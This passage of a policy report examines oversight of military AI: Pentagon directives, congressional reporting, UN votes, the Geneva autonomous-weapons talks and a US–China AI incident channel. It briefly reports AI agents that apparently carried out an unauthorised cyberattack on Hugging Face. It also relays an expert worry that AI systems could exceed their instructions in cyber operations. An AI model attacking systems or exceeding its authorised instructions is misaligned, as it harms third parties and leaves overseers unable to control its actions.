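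Their central complaint still holds. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", without giving a number. It asks the undersecretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it is unclear whether anyone has set them. Without a threshold, a programme manager can't tell whether 3,000 trials without a failure are enough. A company's general score for a model doesn't help with that, and the directive doesn't cover the software that recommends targets.

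### What legislators and auditors can see

Khlaaf and Myers West point out that companies keep secret how they build their models and the military classifies how it uses them. An outside inspector needs access to both kinds of information.

The GAO's October 2026 audit shows both the value and the limits of auditing a defence ministry. It found unfinished work and unfilled posts in the Pentagon's responsible AI programme, which was useful to know and embarrassing for the Pentagon. But the auditors were examining management, which they could do without learning how often a targeting system is wrong.

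Inspectors general, who work inside the departments they investigate, can usually see more. The senators who sought an inquiry into the Chinese ship incident asked for these inspectors to have unrestricted access, which suggests the senators expected resistance. The public sees much less. The new targeting doctrine is unclassified, but the latest publicly available edition dates from 2018, and the changes became known only because Bloomberg reviewed the new text.

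Congress has some formal rights to information. The defence act for 2024 requires the defence secretary to tell Congress's defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Committee members may therefore know whether the Pentagon has updated the directive, even though the public doesn't. These reports depend on the Pentagon's own account, and they don't cover the chatbots and targeting software already in wide use.

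Record-keeping could help inspectors more than another committee would. Since September 2026, Pentagon software teams have had to record which AI models and versions they use to write or test code, and a human must approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If the recording requirement had also covered intelligence reports, an inspector could have traced the claim about the ship's cargo to the chatbot in minutes.

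Congress has more power over new organisations than over software. On 30 September Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a plan to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command and notify Congress up to 60 days afterwards. But the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. Senators could use either vote to demand test results. However, the Senate armed services committee's draft defence act for 2027 would create a similar command and let it run its own operational tests, so the officers who want the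 weapons would help to judge them.

Legislators elsewhere have found it just as hard to get firm limits. A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 examining AI in weapons and asked the British government to adopt a definition of an autonomous weapon. The government declined, so the committee had no agreed definition to use when asking how many autonomous weapons Britain has.

India's parliament has less information with which to hold its defence ministry to safety limits. The committee that questioned defence officials in June 2025 heard only about general safeguards, and the ministry doesn't appear to have published any rule that names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon or the tests it must pass. Members of parliament would therefore have to find out whether the ministry has an approval procedure before they could check whether it was followed.

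## Can rival states reduce the risk together?

A defence ministry can't test how a rival's systems will react to its own, so it needs some understanding with a government it doesn't trust. By late November 2026 there was no treaty on military AI, but there were several sets of talks, some non-binding promises and a plan for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents.

### Why AI is hard to limit by treaty

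Nuclear arms control has mostly depended on counting weapons. Under New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, each country could deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads and could send inspectors to the other's bases to check. Satellites can also photograph missile silos, which take a long time to build.

Anyone who has a piece of software can copy it. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a paperback. If a state agreed to delete such a model, no inspector could be sure that it had deleted every copy.

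Software updates are also a problem. If a treaty banned drones that attack without an operator's approval, a fleet could pass inspection and violate the treaty the next day after a change to one setting.

Civilian and military uses also overlap. A model that summarises documents for a bank can do the same for a general, and few governments would give up the civilian use to prevent the military one. Governments would find a ban on military use alone easier to accept, but it would be harder to check, because somebody would have to know what every customer did with the model.

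Inspection could give away secrets, just as a public demonstration can. An inspector who tested whether a program could track mobile missile launchers would probably learn how to hide launchers from it. Cold War negotiators had a similar problem with warheads. They solved it partly by letting crews cover the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

Software has a rough equivalent in the cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A state could hand over the hash of an approved program, and an inspector could later confirm that a drone carried the same program without reading it. But the hash doesn't show what the program does, or what is running on drones the inspector never sees.

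For these reasons, few experts expect a general treaty soon. *'Machine warfare is coming'* (Yang) reports that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, considers a major global convention unlikely in the short term. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) suggests judging the American–Chinese plans as confidence-building measures, since they include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI.

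### Rules for what machines do

Rival states can often observe what each other's machines do, even though they can't see the software. The best precedent for using such observations to reduce risk is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after their warships and aircraft had harassed each other for years, sometimes colliding.

The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other and barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side. Each navy had to give notice of dangerous exercises, and officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement limited no weapons and needed no inspectors, because a captain could see when the other side broke a rule.

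Most accounts credit the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union with making encounters at sea safer, although relations between the two countries were improving anyway. The agreement was little help when a government wanted a confrontation. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over whether the Americans had a right to be there.

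A modern version could require uncrewed boats to keep a minimum distance from crewed warships and to broadcast who owns them. It wouldn't need to define AI, because a drone boat that came too close would break the rule whether a person or a program was steering it. But no such rule could cover a false intelligence report or a faulty warning program, since neither is visible from another ship.

India and Pakistan already have agreements of this sort. Every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of nuclear sites they promise not to attack, including in January 2026, less than eight months after their last conflict. They also notify each other of large military exercises and, under a 2005 agreement, of ballistic missile tests.

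The 2005 agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles, so it did not apply to the BrahMos that India fired by accident in 2022. India took two days to admit the accident publicly, even though the two armies have a hotline. A promise to report stray missiles and runaway drones within minutes would help fill this gap, and neither country would have to show the other any code.

### Votes at the United Nations

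The UN General Assembly can't bind its members on disarmament, but its votes show where governments stand. On 1 December 2025 it adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the operative text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are abolished.

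The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. A United Nations summary lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that all the nuclear-armed states either abstained or voted against, which means that India, China and Pakistan abstained.

The American, British and French votes seem odd because all three had promised something very similar in 2022. They probably objected less to human control itself than to other states making demands about their arsenals and to the link with abolition. Mennesson and Harjani still see some value in the resolution as a basis for further talks. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes it as a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments will limit.

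Although India abstained, Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told the UN on 19 October 2026 that India espouses "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), he also said that India was prepared to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal agreement. The commitment to human control is clearer than anything in the defence ministry's 2018 goals, but like most such promises, it covers only the decision to launch.

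A second resolution covers military AI in general. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia voted against it. Its main new element was a proposal for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In October 2026 the UN announced another initiative on military AI, which ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) links to fears that the technology threatens humanity.

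UN members have also voted on a series of resolutions on autonomous weapons. The First Committee approved the first in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with India and Russia voting against and China abstaining, according to another United Nations summary. India argued that the issue belonged in the separate Geneva talks. In 2025 the full UN General Assembly passed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* by 164 votes to 6. In October 2026, 163 states backed the latest text in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

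The number of supporters has hardly changed in three years, but the main request has become much stronger, going from a report on governments' views in 2023 to negotiations by 2026. It is unclear how India voted in 2026. The full Assembly normally considers the committee's texts in December.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers for the states that accept them. Nearly 130 countries belong to the convention, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. An Indian ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired its expert group on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018, while an Indian task force was looking for ways to use AI in war.

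The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In September 2026 the members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts had also agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

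A review conference that met in November to decide the next steps ended early on the 21st without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. About 100 countries had supported regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed on "develop" instead.

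The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

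Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one without the others, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. The landmine treaty led many states to destroy their mines, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, and several countries near Russia have recently left. An autonomous weapons treaty that the same five states did not join would do little to prevent a war between them. The Geneva talks include all five, and their results are weak for that reason.

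Even a strong protocol would deal with only part of the danger. A ban on weapons that seek out and attack people could make large swarms of them harder to buy and easier to condemn. But nuclear weapons are outside the convention, and the talks don't cover software that only advises a human.

### The military AI summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), started by the Netherlands and South Korea, cover more uses of AI but produce only political statements. The first took place in The Hague in February 2023, and Russia was not invited. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call there to use military AI responsibly.

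At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries again endorsed a document, a "blueprint for action" that mentioned human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed a set of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China did so. India did not endorse the first two documents and does not appear to have endorsed the third.

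Fewer states signed as the texts became more specific. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma. Most would prefer that everyone show restraint, but none wants to do so alone. Changes of government also matter, since it was the Biden administration that signed in 2023 and 2024.

The United States also launched a political declaration in 2023, which more than 50 countries joined. The first version included a commitment to human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions, but the version that other countries endorsed in November did not. The remaining measures included testing, training and ways to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These measures are useful, but China, Russia and India have not joined, and nobody checks whether the members follow them.

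### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The Americans called the subject "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese wrote "AI" and "in November".

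Earlier American and Chinese efforts to discuss AI had not lasted. Officials from the two countries held one formal session in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but no follow-up talks had taken place by May 2026, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). CNAS recommended moving the discussion of AI in nuclear operations to specialists who could work on the details.

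It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed human control of AI there on 19 November, and their governments may regard that as the exchange. Two days before the meeting, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

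| Forum | Legal force | Scope | Who takes part | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on nuclear command | Not binding | AI in nuclear command systems | All UN members | Passed 118–9 in December 2025; US and Russia against, India and China abstaining |
| UN resolution on military AI | Not binding | Military AI in general | All UN members | Approved in committee 166–5 in November 2025; US and Russia against |
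| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Not binding | Autonomous weapons | All UN members | 163 states in favour in committee in October 2026 |
| Geneva talks | A protocol would bind states that accept it | Autonomous weapons | Nearly 130 states, including India, the US, China and Russia | Two more years to develop an instrument, agreed in November 2026 |
| REAIM summits | Political statements | Military AI in general | Invited governments, with companies and researchers | 35 of 85 countries endorsed the text of February 2026 |
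| US–China dialogue | Voluntary | Risks, benefits and incidents | The two governments | Incident channel agreed in September 2026; no operating details published |

The two sides also have to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country could be one trigger for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Officials may stop paying attention to alerts if the threshold is too low, but too high a threshold may mean that the first alert comes during a crisis.

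Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents. This could take longer than setting up the channel. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company realised only on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably carried out the 11–13 July attack on Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, the US government would have had nothing to tell the Chinese government for a week.

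### What American and Chinese experts propose

Shortly before the September meeting, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published paired proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both belong to an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

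The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or most important infrastructure. She worries that an AI system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the target country couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered the attack.

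Jiang would ban AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and would add protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without a shared definition, both countries could make the same promise and mean different things by it. For example, an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute could be in control under one country's definition but not the other's.

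Agreeing on terms is slow. In the same dialogue, each country's experts began a glossary, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) shows that they added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. These experts meet regularly and have no weapons programmes to protect, so official negotiators would probably take longer.

| Measure | Closest precedent | How a rival could check it | What it would miss |
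|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Watch the machines | Errors in intelligence, warning and cyber operations |
| Notice of large drone exercises | India–Pakistan agreement on exercises, 1991 | Compare the notice with what it sees | A surprise attack |
| No AI-launched attacks on nuclear command | India–Pakistan promise not to attack nuclear sites, 1988 | Investigate intrusions that it detects | Hidden intrusions, and whether a human ordered them |
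| Human decision on nuclear use | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Hardly at all | Bad information reaching the human |
| Hotline for AI incidents | US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Compare messages with later actions | Mistakes that nobody has noticed |

The rules on conduct are the easiest to check, and the promises about nuclear decisions are the hardest. Those promises may still be worth making, because each nuclear power has its own reasons to keep a human in charge. The ban on AI-launched cyberattacks falls between the two. A victim may detect an intrusion but be unable to show that software started it, though the attacker would find it harder to dismiss the intrusion as ordinary spying.

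### Would a hotline have helped?

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The two governments set up a direct link the next year. It carried text, not speech, which reduced misunderstandings and gave leaders time to think before they answered.

The link proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were going to help it, not to join the war. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was entering the war.

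Suppose the Americans had boarded the Chinese ship in spring 2026 and found no nuclear parts. Once Washington had traced the claim to a chatbot, it could have told Beijing that the boarding was a mistake, that its troops were leaving and that no other Chinese ship was a target. China might then have waited before sending warships.

Beijing would have had good reason to be sceptical, because a government that had acted deliberately could also blame its AI. Say Beijing begins by thinking there is an even chance that the boarding was deliberate. A government that had made a mistake would admit it 90 per cent of the time, and one that had acted on purpose would claim a mistake 60 per cent of the time. After the message, the chance that the boarding was deliberate is:

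(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40 per cent

The call barely changes Beijing's mind. If Washington also releases the ship and withdraws its forces, and a deliberate aggressor would do all this only 10 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a hotline works best when the sender also does something a liar would be reluctant to do.

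A hotline would have been much less useful before the boarding. Commanders who believed the report would not have wanted to warn the ship's government, and they couldn't have reported an AI error they didn't know about. Americans prevented the boarding by checking a report from their own side.

A crisis channel also works only if somebody answers. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused calls from American officials. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A new channel will have the same problem unless junior officers on both sides are allowed to pass on basic facts without asking permission. Even then, it would be too slow to stop two cyber programs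 that attack each other within seconds.

### Do talks give away more than they gain?

The American and Chinese governments both worry that talks could cost them an advantage. Trump has warned that broad restraints on AI could help China, and Beijing suspects that American technology controls are meant to preserve American dominance. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, thinks that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

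Some of the worry about cooperation is justified. If American officials explain how they test a model for hacking ability, they may show their Chinese counterparts what to build or how to hide it. An incident report can reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it. A government could also use talks to slow its rival down while secretly continuing its own work, and neither side could verify that the other wasn't doing this.

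The objection is strongest against limits on AI development and against sharing test results. It is much weaker against a rule that drone boats keep their distance, or a message that a cyberattack was unauthorised. In the early 1960s American officials let the Soviets know about the coded locks they were putting on nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans.

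One easy step would be to work through hypothetical accidents together. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or widen a war are still lacking. Officers from both countries could discuss a runaway drone or a false warning without describing any real system, and would learn who on the other side would answer their call in an emergency.

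Other nuclear powers could also join the existing pledges. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) proposed that Trump and Xi extend the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons to these countries and have officials work out how to implement and verify it. India could sign the basic pledge without changing its stated policy. It would be harder for India and Pakistan to agree on how to report a stray drone, but doing so would address an accident much like one the two countries have already had.
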